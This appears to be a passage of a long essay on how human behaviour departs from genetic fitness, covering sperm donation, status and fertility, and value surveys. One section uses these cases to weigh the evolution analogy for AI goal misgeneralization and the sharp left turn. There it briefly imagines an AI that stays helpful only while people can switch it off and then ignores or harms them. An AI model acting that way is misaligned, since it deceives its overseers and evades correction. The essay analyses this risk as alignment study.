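According to the comment, a man could father hundreds of children through a British clinic, but clinics in Britain may use one donor's sperm to create no more than ten families. Informal donation avoids that limit but is riskier for everyone involved. Every child has one genetic father, so if all men tried to donate, the average number of children per man would rise only if women chose to have more. The figure of 10,000% therefore applies to one unusual man among many who aren't competing with him.

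These corrections shrink the missed opportunity for most men, but they don't explain why so few show any interest in it. A man who wanted descendants for their own sake would at least look into donating sperm. Most men don't, probably because nothing in the past connected giving away sperm with having children. Donating involves no partner, no sex with another person and no infant to hold, so it engages none of the drives that used to lead to births. If some genes make men more willing to donate, they could spread quickly among donors' descendants, but donors are so few that this would have little effect on the whole population for a long time.

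### Which part is systematic?

Family size, unlike most human goals, is measured in numbers, so the formula for shared and individual departures applies to it. Suppose the target for the Chilean women is six children, roughly the average where people don't limit births. The mean shortfall is 6 − 2.67 = 3.33. Its square is about 11.1 and the variance is 1.85, so the shared part is 11.1 out of 12.95, or 86%. With a target of eight children, it would be 94%.

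These percentages depend on a target that nobody knows and on the choice of group. If the group included women from both South Korea and sub-Saharan Africa, differences between countries would add to the variance. Part of what looks like a shared departure within one country is specific to that country at that time.

The numbers also measure what people do, which is only indirect evidence of what they want. An Amish mother of ten may reach or exceed the target, but if she has a large family because she loves children and thinks God approves, she isn't trying to maximize copies of her genes any more than a childless neighbour is. The systematic departure is that almost everyone lacks that aim and instead has some mixture of sexual desire and attachment to children. People vary widely in how much they want children, how many they consider enough, and what they would give up to have another,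 and much of this variation correlates with the community and decade they live in.

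## Does the drive for status still lead to more descendants?

Sexual desire and love of infants lead to children fairly directly, while the wish for status does so only through the way other people respond. An admired hunter or a feared fighter could gain allies, help in illness and sexual partners, all of which made him more likely to leave descendants. Contraception weakens the step from partners to children but not the other steps, so it is harder to guess how modern conditions have changed this drive's effect on the number of descendants.

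### How widespread is the wish for status?

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. A person can have power without status. For example, a manager who got his job through his uncle can fire his staff even if they don't respect him.

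Their review covers psychology, economics, public health and other fields. Across 123 countries, people who felt respected reported greater well-being. Threats to status also provoke strong reactions. In an analysis of 208 stress studies, tasks on which others could judge people's performance raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as other tasks. In Detroit, threats to status were the most common trigger of deadly conflicts between men, which often began with something as minor as an argument over a pool table.

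Anderson and colleagues argue that people don't want status only because they want to be liked. Status predicts well-being even after researchers adjust for how well others accept a person. To look competent, people also avoid asking for help, even though asking can make others like them more.

The evidence that everyone wants status is weaker than the evidence that everyone likes sweetness. Anderson and colleagues call the cross-cultural research "scant", and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. The 123-country result links respect to well-being but doesn't show that everyone strives for respect. It is also unclear how much of the desire for status is inborn. High rank seems to bring privileges in every human group, so people could learn from experience to want it, and the review describes no experiment on status comparable to giving a newborn sugar water.

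### Dominance and prestige

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two ways people can gain rank: dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, and prestige, which is deference that others give freely.

Henrich and Gil-White's explanation of prestige begins with learning. A young man who copies the best hunter in camp will usually do better than one who copies somebody at random, but copying a difficult skill takes a long time and requires him to be close to the expert. They argue that selection therefore favoured learners who could pick out successful people and ingratiate themselves with them. Experts gain admirers in return for giving learners access to their skills.

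Men can gain rank by winning fights or by earning respect, and both kinds of rank can help them reproduce. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* describes research among Tsimane men in the Bolivian Amazon. Those who could win fights had more children within marriage than other men their age. Men respected for their expertise or character also had more children within marriage, and fewer of their children died. Both groups had more extramarital affairs.

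Psychologists disagree about how separate the two routes are. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) compares theories based on competence, on conflict and on both. A large man can be both frightening and useful as an ally, so his size may earn him both kinds of rank. Anderson and colleagues leave dominance out of their review, while most research on status and reproduction includes it. The evidence that people everywhere want status therefore uses a slightly different definition of status from the evidence that status leads to children.

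### Status and children in nonindustrial societies

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) provides the broadest evidence on reproduction. It combines 288 statistical results from 46 studies. Von Rueden and Jaeggi chose nonindustrial societies to limit the influence of contraception, modern medicine and a preference for small families. The men foraged, herded animals or farmed. The measures of status were physical strength and size, hunting skill, wealth and political influence.

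The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.31. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in reproductive success that status accounted for, about 3.6%. This link is weak, but selection can act on it for thousands of generations.

The strength of the link depended on the measure of success and on whether men could have several wives. In this table, positive numbers mean that high-status men did better:

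| Measure of success | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wives, affairs or early marriage | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's age, productivity or birth spacing | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Status did more to increase the number of children a man had than to keep them alive. Of these measures, the number of surviving children is the closest to fitness. If that number has a standard deviation of three, a man one standard deviation above average in status would have about 0.9 more surviving children than average in a polygynous society, and about 0.6 more in a monogamous one.

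Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that status correlated with reproductive success about as strongly among foragers as among farmers, even though foragers tend to be more egalitarian. The correlation was 0.18 among both foragers and plough farmers, 0.17 among people who farmed garden plots, and 0.29 among herders, though only 15 results came from herders. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* similarly found, in 90 human populations, that inequality in reproduction did not vary much with how people got their food. People lived by foraging for most of human history, so if status had mattered less to foragers' reproduction, the drive for it might have had little effect on fitness until agriculture.

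Rank matters far more in other primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's summary puts the link between male rank and mating success at 0.80 on a transformed scale that can go above 1, which is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. These figures cover only mating, so the fairest human comparison is the 0.20 or 0.13 in the third row of the table.

None of these studies measured how much men wanted status. Selection would favour the desire for status only if men who wanted it more also tended to get it, which is plausible but a separate claim. Good health might also bring a man both respect and children without either causing the other. The analysis includes only men, although Anderson and colleagues found little difference between men and women in the desire for status.

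### What happened in rich countries

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Vining argued that the rich and successful had the fewest children in modern urban societies. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by evolution. If people use favourable circumstances to spread their genes, the rich and successful should have the most children. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, and sociobiologists cited this group most often.

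Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, replied that researchers should compare men's status with their potential fertility rather than their number of children. Potential fertility was estimated from how often a man had sex. In a sample of French-Canadian men, status had no correlation with the number of children but accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in potential fertility. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have more children if contraception and monogamy did not prevent it.

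The general point is reasonable, but the figure of 62% is hard to accept as a measure of lost births. It is higher than the share that rank explains in other primates, about 44% if the correlation is 0.66. The estimate presumably depends on men's reports of their sex lives, and having sex more often with one partner adds little to the number of children she can have. More than a third of the foraging societies in von Rueden and Jaeggi's sample also practised monogamy, partly because of contact with Christianity, so monogamy is not entirely new.

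*The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Martin Kolk, 2022) uses national registers that link people's tax records to their children to add up the yearly incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970. Men with the lowest incomes had fewer than 1.5 children on average, and men with higher incomes had well over two. Men with the very highest incomes averaged nearly 3.5 children if they were born in 1940 and nearly 2.5 in later cohorts. Most of these men became fathers after 1960, so Sweden does not fit Vining's pattern.

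For Swedish women, the relationship between income and number of children reversed within a generation. Women with very low incomes had the most children among those born in 1940 but the fewest among those born in 1960. In the later group, women with incomes slightly above the middle had the most. These figures include parental leave pay and child allowances, which raise mothers' incomes. *Income and fertility*, Kolk's summary of the research, reports that the relationship for labour income alone turns positive only for women born in the 1970s.

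Much of the Swedish pattern comes from people with low incomes who have no children. *Evidence from Finland and Sweden on the relationship between early-life diseases* reports that 25.4% of men and 16.6% of women in its two-country sample were childless. In Finland, 37.4% of the least educated men were childless, compared with 27.7% of men overall.

Education gives similar results in the Nordic countries. Jalovaara, Neyer and colleagues used registers from four of them and found that better-educated men still had more children. Better-educated women used to have fewer, but that difference has disappeared in every country except Finland. Outside the Nordic countries, it often remains. *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, which uses national surveys from Japan, found that men with degrees were more likely to have children in all but the oldest cohort, while among women born between 1956 and 1970,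 those with degrees had fewer children.

None of this shows that ambition causes people to have more children. Fatherhood can raise a man's earnings, and a man who expects a family may work harder. Women may also avoid poor men as partners, however ambitious the men are. Income is also an imperfect measure of status, since some groups respect people for things other than income.

Men with higher status still have more children in at least some rich countries, but the difference has become small compared with what their resources would allow. In the later Swedish cohorts, the richest men had about one more child than the poorest, although they could have afforded several more.

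### What people learn to be admired for

Everyone with a working sweet receptor detects sugar in much the same way, but no comparable receptor detects status, so people have to learn what their group respects, which varies from group to group. A sports team values athletic ability, which is of little use to a team of engineers. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people in the United States sought status by showing competence, while Latin Americans emphasized generosity. Among the Tsimane, a man can earn prestige through hunting, public speaking, or newer skills such as finding his way around the market town.

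What people learn also affects how they react to an insult. In one experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, a researcher's assistant bumped into male participants and swore at them. Men from the American South, where toughness earns more respect, became angrier than northerners, and their testosterone and cortisol rose more.

A monk, a general and a musician may all want the respect of the people around them. If so, the same drive for status has helped to give them quite different goals, and they spend their lives on prayer, war and practice. Status may not be the only reason for any of these choices. The monk may have come to love God for God's own sake, even if he first took up religion because he admired a priest.

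The monk also shows how far a learned aim can depart from fitness. A diet cola drinker still seeks sweetness, but monks can give their highest respect to men who have renounced children altogether. In a community that admires large families, the same drive for status could increase births, so its effect on fitness depends on what people admire.

In the nonindustrial societies, the different routes to status had similar links to reproduction. Von Rueden and Jaeggi quote the anthropologist William Irons, who proposed that most societies count as success whatever makes biological success probable. That is less true where respected careers require years of training. Family size also varies by career. *Educational field, economic uncertainty, and fertility decline in Finland in 2010–2019* cites figures for Swedish women born in the late 1950s with the same level of education. Midwives had 2.39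 children on average, and women who had studied the arts had 1.65. This may be partly because women who want children are more likely to become midwives.

### Why the same drive sets people against one another

One person can rise in rank only if somebody else falls. If ten people compete for places from first to tenth, the average place is 5.5, however hard they all work. Sugar is different, because everyone who likes it can have as much as they want if there is enough.

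People seem to want more respect than others get, not just enough. *Striving for superiority* reports an experiment in which 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. Success may not satisfy people for long either. Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which participants randomly chosen to play a highly respected negotiator cared more than others about whether their opponent showed them respect.

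This competition need not be harmful. A person who seeks prestige has to offer others something they value, so rivals may compete by being useful. In a group game that Anderson and colleagues describe, players who learned that the others thought highly of them then gave more to the common fund. Dominance is more dangerous because a person gains it by making others afraid, and people often join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them.

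The shared drive for status can lead people to learn different goals, which keeps many of them out of each other's way. The general and the violinist, for example, do not want each other's positions. Conflict is sharpest between people who have learned to want the same position, such as two officers competing for one promotion. The officers have the most reason to obstruct each other, even though their goals are much closer to each other's than to the monk's.

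## Is "misgeneralization" the right name for these departures?

Writers on AI safety often give the same explanation for people's taste for sweetness, use of contraception and pursuit of status. They say evolution trained people to maximize genetic fitness, and when conditions changed, it became clear that people had learned to want something else. They compare humanity to the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Critics dispute nearly every part of this explanation, including the claims that fitness was a target and that people have missed it. Several of their objections are correct, but they weaken the explanation of human behavior more than the argument about AI.

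### Was fitness ever the target?

Suppose a breeder owns 100 moths and prefers pale ones. One gene sets their colour, and each moth has two copies of it, each either light or dark. Thirty-six moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with 36 of the mixed ones and 8 of the darkest. Each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene.

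The light copies increase from 120 to 5,400, or 45 for each original copy, and the dark copies from 80 to 2,600, or 32.5 for each. The light copies therefore have the higher fitness, but the breeder wanted pale moths, not fitness. The fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeding favoured pale moths. If the breeder had wanted dark moths, the dark copies would have had the higher fitness.

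Some critics think the same is true in nature. The arithmetic doesn't change if birds determine which moths survive, so fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target. The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Dark moths replaced pale ones in England's sooty industrial cities, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. In bacteria, the changes can repeat in a cycle. Bacteria that make both a poison and its antidote kill off their rivals, but once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy. Selection then removes the poison and later the antidote, until making poison is an advantage again. On this view, selection never steered human ancestors toward any single thing, and a developer who rewards a model for the same thing throughout training should have more success in steering the model toward it.

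The reply is that the breeder could have picked a colour by tossing a coin, and the choice would still have determined which moths reproduced. In sooty cities, by contrast, dark moths spread because birds overlooked them and they lived to breed. The favoured colour changed, but it was always the one that helped moths reproduce. That regularity is enough for a comparison with AI.

One could even describe fitness as a single enormous trait that includes growing long fur in the cold, short fur in the heat, and so on for every situation an animal might meet. Selection has favoured that trait all along. No animal has all of it, because no genome or brain could hold so many instructions, so animals follow simpler rules that used to work. A developer can face the same problem even if the training target stays fixed. Training rewards any goal that produces the desired behaviour during training, and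 a model may learn a simpler goal than the intended one, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to move right.

The behaviour that earns reward can change during AI training too. When a Go program learns by playing against copies of itself, a tactic that beats weak opponents stops earning reward once the copies learn to block it. The critics answer that winning at Go means the same thing throughout, whereas selection favours the bacteria's poison at one time and disfavours it at another. This distinction is fair, but it mostly affects how hard a goal is to learn. A model can learn the wrong goal even when the reward stays the same.

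### Old drives with new results

The same critics argue that people still pursue what selection favoured. Selection favoured parents who looked after their children, and most parents still do. It also favoured sexual jealousy, which people still feel. Computer games are new, but people play them for company, for a good story or to feel competent, and foragers wanted those things too.

Limiting family size isn't new either. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide among the Ayoreo, who foraged in Bolivia. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and tend to want fewer of them than farmers, whose children soon become useful workers. People may therefore always have weighed children against other things, and modern wealth may have led them to want fewer again, as foragers do.

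This rightly corrects the idea that sexual desire alone used to produce children until contraception suddenly separated sex from reproduction. It doesn't explain why birth rates have fallen so low. A forager population with South Korea's current rate of 0.76 children per woman would shrink by more than 60% each generation even if every child survived. If foragers had often given so little priority to having children, they would have left few descendants.

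A more general reply is that the drives are the same but their results have changed. For most of history, nobody could do much to eradicate a disease. Once people understood how diseases spread, they wiped out smallpox within a short time. Curiosity, compassion and the fear of death were all old drives, but they led to actions nobody had taken before because the circumstances were new.

An AI model could change its behaviour in the same way, without acquiring a new desire. Suppose a model wants something useless to people, and has learned that keeping them happy gets it more of what it wants. It is helpful while they can switch it off, but once they no longer can, the same desire may lead it to ignore or harm them.

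The critics answer that the smallpox campaign would have made sense to people in the distant past, who also hated disease and might have cheered the doctors. If AI models carried their drives into new situations as people have, we might be pleased with the result. But ancient people would have approved because they shared the doctors' drives. Our approval of what a model does with new abilities would likewise depend on whether we share the drive it had before it gained them.

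The critics accept that a drive can outlast the conditions in which it served its original function, and that behaviour may then depart by some unknown amount from what the training process favoured. They reject the claim that human history shows the departure will be catastrophic. They seem to be right on both points. Human history shows that such departures can happen, but the size of the human departure is evidence about only one species and its technology.

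### Is a large population a success?

Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* also defends evolution's record, proposing to score it by how many copies of a species' genes exist. Because there are so many humans, they score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape. If intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier civilizations whose builders died out, perhaps dinosaurs or elephants; they have found none. People fear that AI will cause extinction, which would be a score of zero, but evolution's score rose enormously when intelligence appeared in humans.

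Cannell concedes that we could only have found ourselves in a species that had not died out, so the argument relies on the absence of ruins from other intelligent species. That absence is weak evidence, because if no other species ever became intelligent enough to build cities, there has been only one trial, and it is still under way.

The main reply, in a comment on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, is that natural selection promotes variants that become more common relative to their competitors, rather than increasing the total number of genes. The comment's example is an imaginary gene that helps its carriers compared with everyone else but lowers the whole population's reproduction.

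Suppose each animal in a population of 1,000 leaves one surviving offspring when none carries the gene. Suppose also that when half carry it, carriers leave 0.98 on average and the others leave 0.9. The next generation then has 490 carriers and 450 others, so the population has shrunk to 940. Even the carriers have fewer offspring than they would have had without the gene. Yet the gene's share has risen from 50% to about 52%, and it will keep rising. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear from the population even though it made the population larger.

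One reader objects in the comments that relative frequency gives absurd results as a measure of success. A gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. Cannell argues that groups and species also compete, so selection at those levels works against genes that harm the whole population. The other side replies that competition within populations has a far larger effect. It also calls Cannell's measure a "retcon", a term for changing a story's past to fit later episodes. If we decide what a search was for only after seeing what it produced, we have to count every search as a success.

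The reply is right about how selection works, but the size of the human population is poor evidence of what people want. Another commenter suggests measuring success by a species' total body mass, and finds that only cattle beat humans, because humans breed them for food. That doesn't mean cattle care more than people do about spreading their genes.

Many people knowingly have fewer descendants than they could, and the size of the human population doesn't change that. Cannell's figures are more relevant to how bad the result has been. A process can produce creatures that don't care about what it selects for but still achieve a great deal of it for a long time.

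### Is liking ice cream a mistake?

Quintin Pope's objection is more technical and better shows where the word "misgeneralization" goes wrong. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) contrasts evolution with what an animal learns during its life. Together, the animals in one generation take many billions of learning steps. When they die, what they learned is lost, and differences in reproduction slightly change the mix of traits in the next generation.

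Elsewhere, Pope applies the contrast to ice cream. A person eats some, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and the person becomes more likely to eat it again, which is the normal effect of reward. An observer who knew which experiences the person's brain had rewarded could have predicted the result. A modern person also never lived in the Pleistocene, so this brain was not trained in that environment and then tested in a modern one. Foragers and modern people have similar brains that learned from different experiences.

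The ice cream eater has learned the right lesson from the reward, unlike the agent in CoinRun, which learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. A human error comparable to the agent's would be that of a child who enjoys ice lollies, wrongly concludes that licking cold things is pleasant, and gets stuck to a frozen lamp post.

Pope infers that the ice cream case should worry AI developers very little. A model would pick up a bad habit this way only if it showed the behaviour during training and was rewarded for it. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, and they can correct a reward that produces behaviour they dislike. Evolution could not control a person's experiences or adjust their rewards during their life.

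But Pope's account still leaves a mismatch between the reward circuitry and fitness. Eating ice cream matches what the circuitry rewards, but those rewards match fitness badly when sugar is cheap. AI researchers call the equivalent problem in a model outer misalignment, meaning that the training objective differs from what the developers want. They use inner misalignment for a model that learns a different goal from the one its objective rewarded. Developers can easily cause outer misalignment, because they often train on what is easy to measure. For example, they train language models to predict text, although they mainly want useful answers.

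"Misgeneralization" is therefore the wrong word for an individual who likes ice cream, though it fits the species somewhat better. Past selection favoured genes that make sweetness rewarding, and in new conditions the same genes produce skilful behaviour that does less for fitness. The term "evolutionary mismatch" describes this without suggesting that anyone learned the wrong lesson.

For AI, whether a wrong goal is called "misgeneralization" affects which remedy to try. More varied training may help if a model learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but if the reward itself is wrong, more training on it will make the model better at pursuing the wrong thing. Companies that reward the same wrong thing might therefore get models with the same wrong goal, even if none of the models misgeneralized.

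### What does selection shape?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay with several objections to the whole comparison between evolution and AI training, includes the obvious one that evolution has no goals. This objection matters little, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI model's internal numbers during training, has no goals either. The essay itself gives a version of the comparison that treats fitness as a score rather than a goal.

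Its more original objection is that "gene" can mean either a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity that passes on a trait, and selection acts on the second. If selection favoured DNA molecules as such, animals could easily raise their fitness by packing extra copies of the genome into every cell. They don't, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. The essay criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for writing that people may care about passing on some of their traits but not about their genes, because passing on traits is passing on genes in the sense that selection acts on. Since most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, the essay concludes that humans are fairly well aligned with what selection favoured.

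The point about DNA is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Because all humans are so similar, a future full of other people's children would satisfy a wish for many people like oneself, but it wouldn't make one's own heritable traits more common. Selection favours traits that spread faster than their alternatives, and few people care whether their own traits do.

The essay also argues that selection shapes a genome, which then has to grow into an adult in whatever environment it is in, while AI training shapes the finished model. No genome could guarantee that every adult would want something as abstract as genetic fitness. Evolution's failure to produce such adults is therefore very weak evidence that developers will fail when they train a "brain" directly. The nearest equivalent in AI would be trying to give a model good goals by choosing only its basic design and training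 settings, which nobody attempts.

This is the most damaging of the essay's objections because the reason it gives for the gap in humans may not apply to AI. The objection doesn't show that training a model directly will succeed, though, and direct training failed in CoinRun.

The essay accepts a weak version of the argument, that selecting by some criterion can produce something whose goals differ from that criterion. For anything stronger, it favors studying AI models directly. Similarly, knowing that most wars kill fewer than a million people adds almost nothing to direct estimates of a particular war's casualties.

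### From people to AI

Soares separates two claims that people often confuse in this debate. The first is that people don't maximize fitness and regularly trade it for other things. The second is that if an AI cared about good outcomes only in the way people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares believes both but expects the second to be more controversial.

To support the claim about people, Soares imagines a surgeon offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. If the change made you less attractive to partners, the surgeon would correct for that too. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept at once, but most people would refuse. Most parents would also still love their children if the children somehow exchanged their genomes for silicon. The objections above don't undermine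 the claim, because people can love their children, follow the drives that selection gave them and belong to a very numerous species without maximizing fitness.

The human record can't settle the claim about AI. Soares argues that two goals which agree in ordinary conditions tend to call for different actions when somebody pursues one of them to an extreme. With better technology, an AI that cared partly about human welfare and partly about something else might find that it could get far more of the other thing by neglecting people. Soares calls it wishful thinking to hope that living among other agents would teach an AI fairness and cooperation, as it may have taught humans. The outcome depends on how strongly the AI pursues its other goals, whether those goals compete with human needs for resources, and whether anyone can stop it.

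Yudkowsky and Soares present the analogy to a wide audience in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases their core argument as the claim that even if we know how selection or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in other conditions. Ice cream, sucralose, contraception and the peacock's tail all reflect preferences that would have been hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it.

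That conclusion is much stronger than the claim that tastes are hard to predict, and reviewers objected to the step from one to the other. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, try out clever test cases and make changes, and no companies that needed to sell a useful product and obey the law. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that selection works only through the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every number in a model. They think a better comparison is a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, and who will very probably come to agree. The three run an AI company and describe their essay as a reply to critics of their work, so they have a stake in the answer, but the difference they describe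 between selection and gradient descent is real.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also notes that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, while training can adjust trillions of numbers after each batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion to Barnett and colleagues. They argue that a small genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so it was simpler for selection to build people who really were friends. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without friendly motives. They also warn readers to use biological analogies with care.

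The two sides are partly answering different questions. Barnett and colleagues mainly ask how closely a model's behaviour follows its training, and finer control probably helps with that. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the behaviour comes from the motives that would produce it in a person, which finer control doesn't guarantee. CoinRun gives some support to each side. Control over every number in the network didn't prevent the problem, but moving the coin in a few training levels greatly reduced it. Kraus's engineer can therefore make a large difference if she thinks to move the coin.

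### Departing from a measure

We can describe a shared departure without saying that evolution wanted anything, using only a measure and a set of options. Inclusive fitness is a sensible measure because it roughly determined which traits spread. A person departs from it when they pass up an option that would leave more copies of their genes, assuming everyone else behaves as before. The departure is shared if nearly everyone passes up the same kind of option, even when they know about it and could easily take it.

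The condition about everyone else is necessary because selection changes the shares of gene variants in a population. If every couple in a country had half as many children, no gene variant's share would change. The shares add up to 100%, so gains and losses cancel out regardless of what people want. If we scored people by changes in their genes' share, the mean in the earlier formula would be zero, and the shared part of the departure would also be zero by definition. So we have to ask what each person could have done.

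Sperm donation clearly meets this test. A man who donated while others did not could greatly increase his genes' share of the gene pool, yet hardly any men consider it. Diet cola doesn't meet it, because people probably lose few or no descendants by drinking it.

An AI model's departures can be measured against a real goal, because developers want their models to behave in particular ways. But different developers want different behavior. Suppose one company wants its model to do whatever users ask, and another wants its model to refuse dangerous requests. If both models do whatever users ask, they have the same goal, but only the second has departed from what its developer intended.

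## Why do people share drives yet differ so much in their values?

The monk, the general and the violinist may have the same drive for status and still want quite different lives. To explain this, it helps to know how much people's values vary, and whether they vary mainly between nations or between neighbours.

### Patience, risk and trust in 76 countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the broadest data, which come from the Global Preference Survey. The polling company Gallup questioned 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together have about 90% of the world's population. Each country's sample was representative and usually included about 1,000 people. The questions covered patience, altruism, trust, and willingness to take risks, return favours and punish unfair treatment.

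To measure patience, interviewers asked people to imagine choosing between some money today and a larger sum in twelve months. Each answer determined the next offer, so five choices were enough to find roughly which offer would make a person equally happy with either option. To measure altruism, they asked how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros, or a comparable local sum, the person would donate. Falk and colleagues had selected the questions that best predicted what people did in experiments with real stakes.

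Countries clearly differ. National averages vary by at least one standard deviation on every preference, and the ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. But people within a country differ much more. Only about a tenth of the total variation lies between countries:

| Preference | Share between countries, as measured | Share if half the variation is noise |
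|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 27% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 25% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | 24% |
| Taking risks | 9.0% | 18% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 16% |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | 14% |

The measured shares are probably too low, because people answer the same question somewhat differently on different days. This inconsistency makes neighbours look more different than they are, but it mostly cancels out in an average of 1,000 people. Repeated answers to questions like these typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, which suggests that the true shares are nearly twice as large. Falk and colleagues are confident that the true shares don't exceed 50%.

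Even the largest regional differences leave a lot of overlap. Western Europeans average 0.49 standard deviations above the world mean for patience, and South Americans average 0.21 below it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Western European will be more patient than a randomly chosen South American about 70% of the time.

Sex, age and ability don't explain much of the variation either. Women were less willing than men to take risks in 95% of the countries, but the average difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Country, sex, age and self-rated skill at maths together explain 11% to 17% of the variation, depending on the preference. Some of the rest is noise, but much of it must come from differences between people of the same sex, age and country.

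These figures measure only how people differ. Falk and colleagues set the world average for each preference to zero, so m is zero by design in the formula for shared and individual departures. If everyone became more patient by the same amount, every score would stay the same.

### A ranking that most nations share

It is easier to see what people have in common when they rate several values on the same scale. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used a questionnaire in which people rated how important each of 56 or 57 values, such as honesty or wealth, was as a guiding principle in their lives. Ratings ran from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi grouped most of these values into ten broad types.

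In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, benevolence ranked first on average. Benevolence covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards people one is close to. Self-direction, meaning independent thought and choice, tied for second with universalism, which is concern for justice and equality beyond one's own group. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition followed in that order, and power came last.

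Most nations came close to this ranking. Each nation's ratings correlated at 0.92 on average with the combined ratings of the other nations. The figure was 0.90 for schoolteachers in 56 nations and 0.91 for students in 54. African samples fitted less well, at 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. The black African samples put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight, and African nations agreed closely with one another. A few of these samples gave less reliable answers, perhaps because people had to rate abstract principles without context.

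Nations can agree closely in their values even when neighbours differ greatly, because individual differences cancel out in a national average. For example, if half the people in each of two towns rate loyalty 7 and tradition 1, while the other half rate both 4, each town averages 5.5 for loyalty and 2.5 for tradition. The towns' averages match exactly, even though the residents within each town disagree.

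Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common ranking reflects what groups need in order to survive. Above all, members have to cooperate with the people closest to them. They also have to work and solve problems, and they need some freedom to satisfy their own desires or they will stop contributing. Parents and teachers everywhere would therefore encourage helpfulness more than the pursuit of wealth. Schwartz and Bardi also expect most people to resist values that clash with human nature. But much of their explanation doesn't require an inherited preference for benevolence, since societies might all teach it because a society that didn't would fall apart.

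The ranking appears early in life. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand already had the priorities typical of adults. The ranking may still be learned, since by age seven children have heard adults praise sharing for years.

Power came last despite evidence that people in many societies want respect. This is partly because Schwartz and Bardi count wealth as part of power but social approval as part of achievement, which came in the middle. The questionnaire also asks about principles, and a person can have a strong drive without regarding it as a principle. Few people would say that being above their neighbours guides their life. People who rank power low need not be lying, because answers to the questionnaire predict behaviour such as voting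 and the choice of a university subject.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, also found more agreement than disagreement between countries. The largest of their three datasets covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. They conclude that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. In their data, only conformity values seemed to be both shared within a culture and different between cultures.

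How much values differ between countries depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) notes that earlier estimates of culture's share of the variation range from 2% to 36%. Its analysis of 243 survey variables found large differences between countries in religious values, sexuality and beliefs about outsiders, but smaller ones in economic values and in the qualities people want children to have. Saucier and colleagues (2014) likewise found some of the largest differences in religion, family roles and ethnic nationalism. Religion and family life are closely connected to how many children people have.

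### What twin studies can and can't show

Twin studies like those of sweet liking estimate heritability, the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences. The simplest method subtracts the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins. It then doubles the result, because fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary.

Suppose identical twins' scores for sociability correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25. Heritability is then 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 40%. Growing up in the same home accounts for 0.45 − 0.40, or 5%, of the variation. The remaining 55% comes from experiences the twins don't share and from noise in the test.

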